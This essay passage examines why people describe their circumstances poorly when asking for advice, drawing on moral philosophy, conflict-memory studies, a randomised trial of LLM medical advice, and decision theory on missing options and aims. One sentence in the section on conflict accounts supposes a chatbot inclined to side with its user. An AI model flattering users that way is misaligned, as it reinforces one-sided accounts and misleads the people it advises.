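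It has not occurred to John to give up his seat, so he has not decided against it. He may have the same principles as Joan and be just as willing to help. If Joan nudged him and said that the woman looked tired, he would probably see it at once. A few words from somebody present can therefore make up for a failure of perception in a single case, but they do not make John more likely to notice the next passenger.

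Sometimes a person misses what matters even after being told about it. In another of Blum's cases, Julio tells his supervisor, an administrator named Theresa, that he has a painful leg condition. She accepts that the company must make allowances for him, but she cannot take in what the pain is like for him. She offers less than he needs and gives him the impression that he should pull himself together. If Theresa asked for advice about a difficult employee, she could mention the leg and still make it sound like an excuse.

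### Learned rules of salience

Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, agrees that moral judgement depends on seeing situations in the right way, but thinks that learned rules make this possible. She introduced these "rules of moral salience" in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985) to solve a problem in Kant's ethics. Kant asks people to test the principle they plan to act on. Somebody who does not realise that his plan involves deceiving a customer will test a principle that does not mention deceit, and the plan will pass.

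The rules of moral salience come before this test. People usually acquire them in childhood and use them to recognize features that call for moral attention, such as injury, deceit or need. The rules do not determine what to do about these features. A child who has learned that hurting people always needs a justification will notice when a game becomes rough, long before she could explain the rule, but she may still have to think about whether to stop the game.

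Herman thinks moral literacy takes more than memorising a list. Metapsychology's *Moral Literacy*, a review of her later book, explains that it also involves emotional and motivational dispositions, and depends on how people were brought up as children. *Rethinking our Maxims* (2001) accepts the Kantian claim that virtue requires internalised patterns of awareness, but argues that Kantians would then have to change how they understand maxims, the principles on which people act. Herman's view is therefore closer to McDowell's than the word "rules" suggests.

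The difference still matters in practice, because if rules guide perception, an adviser can state some of them. The rule "When somebody's work suddenly gets worse, consider whether he is ill" might have been enough to make the worker think of the appointments. She would still have needed to recognise signs of illness, but she would have known to look for them.

Other accounts also divide the ability into parts, some of which are easier to put into words. Jacobs (2023) holds that recognising ethically salient features takes a trained sensibility, certain habits of desire and fluency in a repertoire of ethical concepts. *Mistakes We Make* lists moral principles, moral concepts and skills for generating context. Conversation can supply a principle or a concept fairly quickly, as when Sliwa's adviser tells someone that he has been the victim of intellectual theft. Sensibility and habits take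 much longer to change, so an adviser who exchanges one or two messages with a stranger is unlikely to change them.

Particularists, who deny that moral judgement depends on general principles, think that people can perceive what matters without rules. Andy Clark disagrees, arguing that people need rules to solve moral problems together. Tsu gives particularism a limited defence against several arguments that rules are necessary. Even if Tsu is right about how one person perceives a situation, Clark's point seems strong for advice. An adviser and advisee who cannot look at the situation together need something general to talk about, and a rough rule that both understand may help them even if neither would use it alone.

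Learned rules can also make people overlook things. If everyone at a firm has learned to treat tiredness as laziness, a worker there will reliably mistake an ill colleague for a lazy one, and so will an older colleague she asks for advice. An outsider may then give her better advice, despite knowing less about the case.

### Perception or quick inference

A common objection is that "perception" is just a name for fast inference. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman imagines someone who turns a corner and sees children set fire to a cat. She sees that this is wrong without having to work it out. But Harman thinks she sees it only because she already holds moral beliefs. In *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2018), Pekka Väyrynen argues that habitual and implicit inference can explain such experiences without any special moral perception.

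Hole, in *Nussbaum on Moral Perception and the Priority of the Particular*, raises a related dilemma for Martha Nussbaum, who holds that we perceive moral particulars prior to ethical principles. If this perception involves inference, general beliefs may already shape it, and it is less clear that the particulars come first. If it does not, it is hard to see what one person could say to another who looked at the same scene and saw nothing wrong.

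In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) clarifies what inference is and compares moral perception with the perception of emotion. The comparison helps the case for moral perception because most people can see that a friend is angry without consciously reasoning from his clenched jaw, even though they had to learn what anger looks like. Audi also considers how beliefs and judgements may influence what people perceive, so even a defender of moral perception has to take background beliefs into account.

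If the worker failed because of a background belief, an adviser might be able to correct it. The worker may assume that anyone who is seriously ill takes sick leave. That belief is easy to state and refute, but she would have to mention it or the adviser would have to guess it. People who infer quickly often cannot say which assumptions they used, so calling the process inference makes it sound easier to explain than it may be.

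### Whether the ability is a skill

Many philosophers now compare practical perception with the trained perception of skilled performers. Jennifer Wright argues that moral perception is important by citing research on how expert performers rely on refined perception of their field, though she grants that moral perception has limits. If the comparison holds, people can improve with practice, and someone who describes their circumstances poorly now may do it well in ten years.

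Julia Annas and Hubert Dreyfus both compare virtue with skill but disagree about what skilled people can explain. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Annas argues that a learner who only copies a teacher has not yet acquired the skill. An apprentice builder has to understand why his teacher builds a wall the way he does, so that he can build a different wall somewhere else. Annas holds that the teacher must be able to convey these reasons, and that a virtuous person can likewise partly explain what she does, even if she acts without stopping to think.

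Dreyfus, who developed his view with his brother Stuart, describes five stages from novice to expert. A beginning driver follows rules that ignore the situation, such as changing gear at a given speed. With experience he learns to recognise whole situations, and the expert driver simply does what the situation requires. The brothers warn that an expert who has to state his rules will fall back on those he learned as a beginner, which do not describe what he now does. They apply the same account to ethics.

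If Dreyfus is right, someone with excellent perception may describe her situation no better than a novice would, because her knowledge is largely tacit. Annas would expect her to do better. But Dreyfus and Annas disagree mainly about whether experts can give reasons for what they do. An advisee has the easier task of reporting what she has seen, without having to explain how she recognised its importance.

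Aristotle denied that practical wisdom was a skill, or "art" in the usual translation. His reason was that someone who makes a mistake on purpose is a better craftsman than someone who makes it by accident, but not a wiser person. A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke still has her skill, whereas someone who sees that a friend needs help and deliberately ignores him lacks practical wisdom. This is a good objection to treating all of practical wisdom as a skill. It has less force against treating perception as one, since a torturer or a confidence trickster may be very good at noticing what other people feel.

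He also says that practical wisdom, unlike other reasoned abilities, cannot be forgotten. This is doubtful for the perceptual part. A doctor who stops seeing patients for ten years will probably miss signs she once caught. His claim therefore may not reassure anyone who fears that relying on AI will erode people's judgement.

### When to trust a trained eye

Practice makes people confident more reliably than it makes them accurate. The psychologist Gary Klein studied experienced fire commanders, who usually recognised what to do without comparing alternatives. Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, watched candidates for officer training in a group exercise when he was a young psychologist in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could tell who would lead well. His predictions turned out to be hardly better than guesses.

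*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what is going on or what will happen, and the person must have had a good chance to learn these cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment may still involve a lot of luck, as poker does. Somebody who forecasts the prices of individual shares gets plenty of practice, but the prices are too irregular to learn from. The paper adds that an expert's feeling of certainty is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

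Some everyday situations meet these conditions well. People read each other's faces and tones of voice many times a day, and someone who takes a friend's silence for anger often finds out the truth within minutes. Kahneman makes a similar distinction within psychotherapy in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Therapists can learn which words will calm a patient because they see his reaction at once, but they have much less chance to learn which treatment would serve him best over the years, because they seldom find out.

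Major personal choices meet these conditions poorly. Fred may decide only once in his life whether to move away from a partner. The result will take years to appear, and he will never see how the other choice would have turned out. A divorce lawyer or careers adviser has seen hundreds of similar cases, but is better placed than Fred only if clients come back to say what happened. A newspaper advice columnist gets a lot of practice at reading descriptions but may almost never learn whether they were accurate.

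People who fail to notice something may not find out that they missed it. When Joan offers the woman her seat, she learns straight away whether she read the woman correctly. John gets off the train unaware that he missed anything, because the woman does not complain and nothing in his journey seems to have gone wrong. People who already notice a lot therefore get more of the feedback that would help them improve, while those who notice little get hardly any. If this pattern is common, the gap between them should widen with age, but this prediction would need testing.

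Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a physician in the early twentieth century who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease. Theresa could make a similar mistake. If she treats Julio as a complainer, he may stop telling her when he is in pain, and she will conclude there was never much wrong with him.

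Moral judgements have no obvious form of feedback. Someone can find out that a remark hurt a friend, but she cannot find out in the same way that it was unfair. The closest substitute is often other people's approval or disapproval, which trains her to see what they see. This helps when they see well, but at a firm where everybody mistakes tiredness for laziness, it would make a worker's perception worse.

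These doubts limit Aristotle's advice to listen to older people. A manager who has reported careless staff for forty years without hearing what became of them is used to reporting people, but he has had little opportunity to learn which of them were ill.

### Two models of moral expertise

*Artificial moral experts* (Rodríguez-López and Rueda, 2023) summarises Karen Jones and François Schroeter's distinction between two models of moral expertise. On the intellectualist model, experts know ethical theories, can apply them to the facts of a case, and avoid fallacies. Peter Singer's argument that moral philosophers are well placed to be experts fits this model. On the perceptual model, which comes from particularism and virtue theory, the core of expertise is "a capacity to discern the moral salience of considerations in particular contexts", acquired through habit and practice.

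Rodríguez-López and Rueda point out that the models overlap, since in both, experts give judgements about particular cases that can guide action. One person can also have both abilities. But under the intellectualist model, an expert can do much of her work from a written account, as long as it contains the relevant facts, while under the perceptual model she is at her best when she can watch and listen for herself.

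The two sorts of expert also differ in how easily an advisee can check them. A theorist can set out her argument for the advisee to check for bad steps. Somebody with a trained eye may get the answer right without being able to justify it, as Rodríguez-López and Rueda report of one kind of expert. The advisee then has to rely on a track record, which is seldom easy to find for moral advice.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda also observe that many experts point out important factors people may have overlooked, rather than telling them what to do. The worker needed this kind of help. A retired nurse with no interest in moral theory might have noticed, after ten minutes in the office, how the man held on to the desk, and told her about it.

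## Putting circumstances into words

Even if the worker had been as observant as the nurse, she would still have had to describe what she saw in a message to her adviser. People cannot always put what they notice into words, and they may also describe it unfairly or decide to keep it to themselves.

Suppose Joyce asks an adviser whether her 84-year-old father should keep living alone. Her description could be inadequate in four ways.

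- Joyce has not noticed a fact. Her father has been losing weight, but she sees him every day and the change has been slow.
- She has noticed it but cannot say it. Something about the way he talks has begun to worry her, and each time she tries to write down what it is, she deletes the sentence.
- She says it in a way that misleads. She writes that he refuses to leave the house. He has indeed refused for the past fortnight, but there was a heatwave.
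- She withholds it. She owes her father £6,000, which he could put towards his care, and she is too embarrassed to mention it.

The adviser cannot tell from the message which of these has happened, or whether any of them has. According to the argument from description, poor descriptions come from a lack of practical perception. This explains why Joyce missed the weight loss, but it is a bad explanation of her silence about the debt, which she hides partly because she sees that it matters. If most bad descriptions come from embarrassment or a lack of words, unperceptive people may not be the ones who get the worst advice.

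### Knowing more than one can say

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that much of what people know is not knowledge of facts, and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He rejected the view that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then following it. He argued that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, so if doing it well meant considering another rule first, nobody could ever begin. Kant had used a similar regress to show that applying rules takes judgement. One of Ryle's examples is a wit who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but cannot give anyone a recipe for doing either.

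Joyce has been talking with her father for fifty years. She can hear when his conversation goes wrong, but she has no list of signs to send to an adviser.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this sort of knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but usually cannot say how. He explained that they attend from the features to the face, using the eyes and nose to recognize the person without focusing on either. In an earlier book, he described a pianist who shifts her attention to her fingers and loses her way in the piece. Joyce may likewise find that the harder she listens for what is odd in her father's speech, the more ordinary each remark sounds.

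Polanyi also described a way to communicate some of this knowledge. The police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could put together a fair likeness of somebody he had been unable to describe. Joyce might similarly recognise her worry if an adviser asked whether her father loses words, repeats himself or forgets what he was talking about. The method depends on somebody having collected the right pictures, and Polanyi pointed out that the witness still cannot say how he matches them with his memory.

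In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue against Ryle that know-how is knowledge of facts. "She knows how to ride a bicycle" has much the same grammar as "she knows where to buy a bicycle", and knowing where to buy one is plainly knowing a fact. On their account, someone who knows how to ride knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride. They deny that Ryle's regress follows, because people can act on a fact without considering it first, as they do when they turn a knob to open a door.

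But someone who has never ridden a bicycle can watch a cyclist, learn from a friend that this is a way for her to ride too, and still fall off when she tries. Stanley and Williamson answer that she knows the fact but does not know it under a "practical mode of presentation", which goes with being disposed to act in the right ways. Critics have complained that this reintroduces Ryle's distinction under another name.

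Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, their account does not make the knowledge any easier to report. A cyclist would naturally state what she knows by saying "like this" while riding, which does not help an adviser who is reading a message. Joyce's difficulty does not depend on who is right. Both sides would accept that she knows a fact, that her father is not himself, but she cannot say what makes her think so. She could still write "I can't explain it, but he isn't himself", which is useful to an adviser from somebody who has known him all her life, but she may well delete it because it doesn't sound like evidence.

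### Experiences without a name

In the early 1970s Carmita Wood worked in the department of nuclear physics at Cornell University, where a distinguished professor kept finding excuses to brush against her. After a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and left. When she claimed unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had given up a job she had held for eight years. Wood was ashamed and did not know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and her claim failed.

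The philosopher Miranda Fricker retells the story in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller. Other women at Cornell compared their experiences with Wood's and found them similar. When they planned a public meeting about these experiences, they had no name for them. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before settling on "sexual harassment".

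Fricker calls what happened to Wood a hermeneutical injustice. This occurs when some groups have had little part in forming a society's shared concepts, and the resulting gap in those concepts makes it hard for members of these groups to understand or communicate an important part of their own lives. The professor also lacked the concept, but this did not harm him.

Wood could presumably have listed the incidents, but without a concept to connect them, each might have seemed like flirting or clumsiness, and the official had to fill in a blank on a form. The philosopher Rebecca Mason has objected that women in Wood's position understood well enough that men were mistreating them. If so, Wood mainly lacked a term that the official would also have understood. Shame may also have kept her from explaining, since embarrassed people often say "personal reasons" when they know exactly what the reasons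 are.

Whichever explanation is right, Wood's perception was sound. Much of the problem lay in the language she shared with everyone around her. An adviser who had the concept could have explained it to her in a sentence, but an adviser in 1974 would probably have lacked it too, and might have told Wood that the professor was only being friendly.

### True descriptions that mislead

Joyce's description of the house was true. But a single act can have many true descriptions, and the best-known example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water into a cistern, poisoning a water supply, poisoning the people who live in a villa, and killing a group of war criminals. An adviser who heard only about the pumping might suggest that he rest his arm, without knowing that the water was poisoned.

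Anscombe thought this defeats moral theories that rely on rules. She argued against Kant that a rule against lying is useless until we settle what counts as a relevant description of the act, because any lie can also be described in other ways. She made the same objection to Mill's treatment of murder and theft. In *From Principles to Practice*, O'Neill replies that if this is a problem, it should trouble Aristotelians as much as Kantians, because it affects everyone who judges acts under descriptions, and only the most radical particularists do not.

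O'Neill agrees that a choice of description can have momentous consequences, and mentions disputes about abortion and civil war, in which the same acts are given competing descriptions. The choice also matters, on a smaller scale, in requests for advice. If Joyce moved her father into a care home, she would be moving him somewhere safe and also making him leave the house he has lived in since he married. Many advisers would approve of the move if they read only the first description and hesitate if they read only the second.

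Anscombe suggested that any of us could say what would immediately come to mind as a report for someone "who could not see and wanted to know". An adviser reading a message is in that person's position. O'Neill asks why only one description should come to mind, and whether the wrong one might. She is no more confident in trained perception, because she thinks neither Herman's rules of moral salience nor McDowell's sensitivity includes any way to show that it has picked out the relevant description. The adviser may therefore have reason to check even a perceptive advisee's confident description of her situation.

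The advisee's description settles more of the verdict if the adviser accepts it. O'Neill recalls Kant's distinction between determining judgement, in which someone who sees a bird checks whether it is a chaffinch, and reflecting judgement, in which she tries to work out what sort of bird it is. An advisee who asks "Would it be selfish to move him?" invites the adviser only to check whether the move would be selfish. A good adviser can instead ask what the move would involve.

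### The same quarrel from two sides

People who describe a conflict have usually taken part in it. In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) collected people's stories about being angered and about angering somebody else. Perpetrators generally presented their actions as meaningful and understandable, and tended to treat the incident as a single event that was now over. Victims tended to present such behaviour as arbitrary or incomprehensible. They also placed the incident in a long history and described continuing harm.

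Baumeister and colleagues suggest how both sides might sincerely believe their versions. A victim may stifle her anger through a series of provocations and finally respond to them all at once. The perpetrator knows only about the last one, so he sees her response as an overreaction. If both wrote to the same adviser, he would ask how to deal with a friend who had exploded over nothing, and she would ask how to deal with a friend who had treated her badly for years.

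These stories were about different quarrels, and nobody had an independent record of them, so the comparison cannot show who was distorting the facts. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, solved this by giving everyone the same story to read. Some participants identified with the victim and some with the perpetrator, then retold the story in their own words. Both groups distorted it more than control participants, and to about the same extent, mostly by leaving out facts that did not suit them. Those who identified with the perpetrator left out details that showed how serious the offence was and embellished the excuses, while those who identified with the victim dwelt on the severity and played down anything kind the perpetrator had done.

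In one of the three experiments, Stillwell and Baumeister told some participants to be as accurate as they could, and these participants showed the same pattern. An adviser who asks for an objective account may therefore not get one. The participants had only imagined themselves in the role for a few minutes, with nothing at stake. Someone writing about her own marriage has a much stronger motive to slant the facts, although she also knows many more of them.

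Much of the unfairness in people's accounts of a conflict seems to come from their role in it rather than their character. In *Being hurt and hurting others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) asked 112 children and teenagers, from preschool to tenth grade, for one story about a time when another child had hurt them and one about a time when they had hurt another child. The same children described and judged events differently depending on which side they had been on. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed, so an adviser could not tell from length or detail which side she was hearing.

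Such accounts can mislead an adviser even if the advisee perceives things very well. A victim may correctly notice every slight, and a perpetrator may correctly notice every extenuating circumstance. The best remedy is often to hear from the other person, but an adviser who isn't there can rarely do that. A chatbot inclined to side with its user would make the problem worse.

### Keeping something back

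People withhold facts because they are ashamed, because they fear the adviser will pass them on, or because they think the matter is none of the adviser's business. Sometimes they have good reason to, as Joyce may if she doesn't tell a company's chatbot about her father's bank account.

Withholding facts is the failure that fits the argument from description least well. A person who hides a fact has normally noticed it and has some idea of its importance. Better perception would not lead her to disclose more, and might lead her to disclose less, since she would see more clearly which facts would count against her. She needs an adviser she can trust, which is one reason doctors and lawyers promise confidentiality.

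Some cases mix hiding a fact with avoiding learning it. A man who asks how to get his wife to stop nagging about his drinking may describe the nagging at length and mention the drinking in half a line. He may not be able to say himself whether he was hiding how much he drinks or had avoided keeping count.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Medicine is a good field for measuring what people leave out, because doctors can often agree in advance on the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind, led from the University of Oxford, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

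Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on what the patient should do: look after themselves at home, make a routine appointment with a general practitioner, get urgent primary care, go to an accident and emergency department, or call an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios addressed the reader as "you" and included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to select what mattered.

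Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different large language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most searched the internet or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose one of the five courses of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

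Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full text of the scenarios directly, a test they added after registering their plan for the trial. The table compares the results with what the models mentioned in conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the best course of action, given the full scenario |
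|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

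The control group chose the best action about as often as the chatbot users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so. A possible reason, which the trial did not test, is that a health website works like Polanyi's police pictures. It lists the symptoms of a condition, so a reader can compare them with the scenario without having to describe anything.

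### What the participants left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of these conversations, sometimes in answer to the model's questions, but never did in the other nine. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

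Two participants with the scenario about bleeding on the brain wrote very similar messages to GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to go to hospital and recommended that the other lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, and it is one, because the three symptoms both participants described were alarming enough to call for hospital care. But the second participant had also left out one of the most informative facts in the scenario, perhaps because "terrible" seemed to cover it.

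Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the answers they could get. In Kant's terms, they asked the model to determine whether a given description applied when they needed it to find a description. Another participant deliberately withheld information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. This is a clever way to check an adviser, but it makes the early suggestions worse.

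The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a term not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls the problem a two-way breakdown, in which participants often did not know what information the models needed and the replies mixed good recommendations with poor ones.

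*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) goes further in blaming the models. It argues that they had enough knowledge to ask for the missing symptoms but no objective that would make them ask, because their training rewards continuing a text and pleasing the user, and neither teaches them to notice what is missing. This is a plausible explanation for the nine conversations in which no further information emerged, but it is too strong as a general claim, since the models did sometimes ask.

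### Where the right answers were lost

In the trial, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the full scenario, while people using them did so in less than 34.5 per cent. Poor descriptions of symptoms can explain only part of this gap. Averaged across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69 of every 100 conversations, about 26 fewer than with the full scenarios. Poor descriptions may explain some or all of that difference. In at least another 34 of every 100 conversations, the model named a relevant condition but the participant did not put it in the final answer. More than half of the loss therefore occurred after the model had named a relevant condition.

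Participants had some excuse, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the models as they might judge a person, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

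The two losses are not fully separate. A vague description tends to produce a longer list of possibilities, which makes the right one harder to pick out. A participant who asked only whether to see a doctor might get no diagnosis, however well she had described the symptoms.

The models' own errors were the larger problem in choosing a course of action, which matters more to a sick person than the name of the disease. The doctors had agreed unanimously on the best action from the same text, so a perfect adviser would have been right every time. Given the whole scenario, the models were wrong in nearly 44 cases out of 100. When a participant consulted the model about the scenario, at least 12 more cases in 100 were wrong. For Llama 3, this increase was small enough to be due to chance.

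Participants in the trial also had an easier task than most patients, because somebody had already noticed the symptoms and written them down. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first complaint and a case already put into words the preformulation gap, and argues that a missed warning sign or false reassurance may come from this earlier stage. Joyce's failure to notice her father's weight loss could not have occurred in the trial. But a real patient can check whether a pain gets worse when she bends down, which a participant who has only read about the pain cannot do.

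Random assignment made the four groups comparable, but it also means that the participants had not gone looking for help. The trial shows that members of the public often leave out important facts, but not that those who most need advice leave out the most.

### Whether newer models do better

All three models are now old. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* quotes OpenAI's reply that it has phased out the version in the trial and that its current models answer health questions significantly better, according to internal data. Better models could choose the right course of action more often when given a full scenario. They could hardly improve much on 95 per cent for naming a relevant condition, and most of the loss on that measure occurred in the conversations. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better scores on medical tests would carry over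 to real users.

Their own results give some reason for doubt. They compared participants' performance in the trial with the models' scores on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right. They also replaced the participants with another language model instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the human participants, and their successes did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. A company that tests its chatbot on simulated patients may therefore greatly underestimate the problem of poor descriptions.

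The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages and over time, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report on the trial. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models and members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, published in August, still cites the Oxford trial as evidence of what happens when the public uses these models.

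Tests of newer systems have mostly relied on written cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests accounts for part of the failure they measure. It had no human participants either, so it does not show how people would have described the cases.

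In one variation, the case included friends or relatives who played the symptoms down. The symptoms themselves were unchanged, but the recommendations in borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. The estimated odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide uncertainty range of 3.7 to 36.6. If Joyce added to an otherwise complete message that her brother thinks she is fussing, she might get worse advice even though what she added was true.

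## Aims and options the advisee leaves out

Joyce asks whether her father should keep living alone. Her question allows for two options, staying as he is or moving into a care home. She hasn't said what she wants for him, although her worry suggests she is thinking mainly of his safety. Even if she reported every fact about his weight, his speech and the heatwave, an adviser who only answered her question would consider just those two options and judge them by a single aim.

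### What decision theory takes as given

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, starts from the point Joyce has already reached. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). According to *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018), his system is based on sets of acts, consequences and possible states of the world, and on an idealised person's preferences among the acts. Each act leads to some consequence in each state. Moving to a care home might lead to prompt help if Joyce's father falls, and to a dull year if he doesn't. Someone whose preferences are consistent in the ways Savage required chooses as if she multiplied the value of each consequence by its probability and picked the act with the highest total. But she needs a list of acts before she can start, and the theory has no method for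 finding ones she hasn't thought of or deciding which consequences to care about.

Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains Savage's term with two proverbs he used. In a small world people can always look before they leap, while in a large world there are some bridges they cannot cross until they come to them.

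Nobody can list everything that may happen to a man of 84 over the next five years, so Joyce's decision, unlike a bet on a die, does not belong to a small world. She can still draw up a table with two options and a few outcomes, but even flawless calculations will not show her what she left out.

### The cost of a missing option

The loss from an advisee's incomplete list of options is the value of the best available option minus the value of the best listed one. If A is the set of available options, L the set of listed ones and V(a) the value of option a, the loss is max_{a ∈ A} V(a) − max_{a ∈ L} V(a).

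Fred, who is thinking of leaving his hometown, might ask an adviser whether to stay with his partner or separate and go. On a scale from 0 to 100, staying is worth 40 to him, separating is worth 55, and a trial year apart, which he hasn't thought of, is worth 80. An adviser who compares the two listed options perfectly will recommend separating, which leaves Fred 25 points worse off than the trial year would. If she compares them badly and recommends staying, he will lose another 15. Better judgement about the listed options can therefore gain him at most 15 points.

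This loss is separate from the ceiling that a poor description puts on advice, since it would arise even if the adviser knew every relevant fact about staying and separating. Listing more options doesn't always reduce it. Ten more options worth 50 each would leave Fred's loss at 25, while adding just the trial year would remove it.

An advisee can also leave out options by describing them too broadly. *What Are Our Options?* points out that which option is best depends on how broadly or narrowly we construe the options. When Joyce writes "keep living alone", she probably means that nothing will change. Her father could also live alone with an alarm round his neck, or with a carer who calls every morning. An adviser who rejects "living alone" because of the risk of a fall may reject all three arrangements after considering only one.

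### Whether an option counts if the person doubts it

The formula includes every action open to Fred, whether or not he knows about it. The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks a different set of actions matters when we ask what a person ought to do in light of her own beliefs. *What are our options? (again)* quotes his example of Jane, who is hiking and comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and that would be the best thing she can do, but the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts she can get across. Hedden says she ought not to try.

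Hedden (2012), in *Options and the subjective ought*, wants a person to be able to carry out each of her options, and he wants her options to depend only on her state of mind. He therefore treats her options as the decisions she is able to make, rather than as outward actions such as fording a creek. *Options must be external* (2020) argues that nobody could have any options under both requirements. If someone is secretly ready to interfere with Jane's brain when she is about to decide to turn back, she cannot make that decision, although her state of mind is the same as it would be if she were alone. Any other decision could be blocked in the same way, so no state of mind guarantees that she can make a particular decision. The paper concludes that we should drop the second requirement.

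An adviser can help Jane whoever is right. A ranger who has watched dozens of walkers cross at that spot could tell her that she will manage it. Her doubts would fade, and fording the creek would become a sensible choice on either view. Like Jane, advisees may often leave out options because they have considered and wrongly dismissed them.

### How a missing aim reverses a ranking

If pressed, Joyce might say she wants her father to be safe and to have company. The table scores her two options out of ten on each aim and gives the aims equal weight.

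| Aim | Living alone | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | 9 |
| Company | 5 | 6 |
| **Total for the aims she listed** | **9** | **15** |
| Control over his own day | 9 | 2 |
| **Total with the missing aim** | **18** | **17** |

The care home leads by six points on the aims Joyce listed. She left out her father's control over his own day, which favours living alone by seven points, so adding it reverses the ranking. If it had favoured living alone by only five, the care home would still have led. An aim that both options serve equally well doesn't change the ranking, however much Joyce cares about it.

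### How many of their own aims people miss

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list what they want from an important decision. They asked business students to write down every aim that mattered to them in choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. The students then saw a list of about 30 possible aims, ticked those that were relevant to them, and marked which of those matched aims they had already written down. The table gives the averages.

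| Decision | Participants | Relevant aims ticked | Already on the participant's own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree programme (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Degree programme (weekend students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In every group, participants had missed slightly more than half of the aims they later called relevant. The missed aims were often important. Among the weekend students, who ranked their aims about a week later, 35 per cent had not written down the one they ranked first. The internship students were making the decision at the time, had a week to think about it, and were encouraged to consult other people. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the aims they had missed at 6.8 on average and those they had listed at 7.4.

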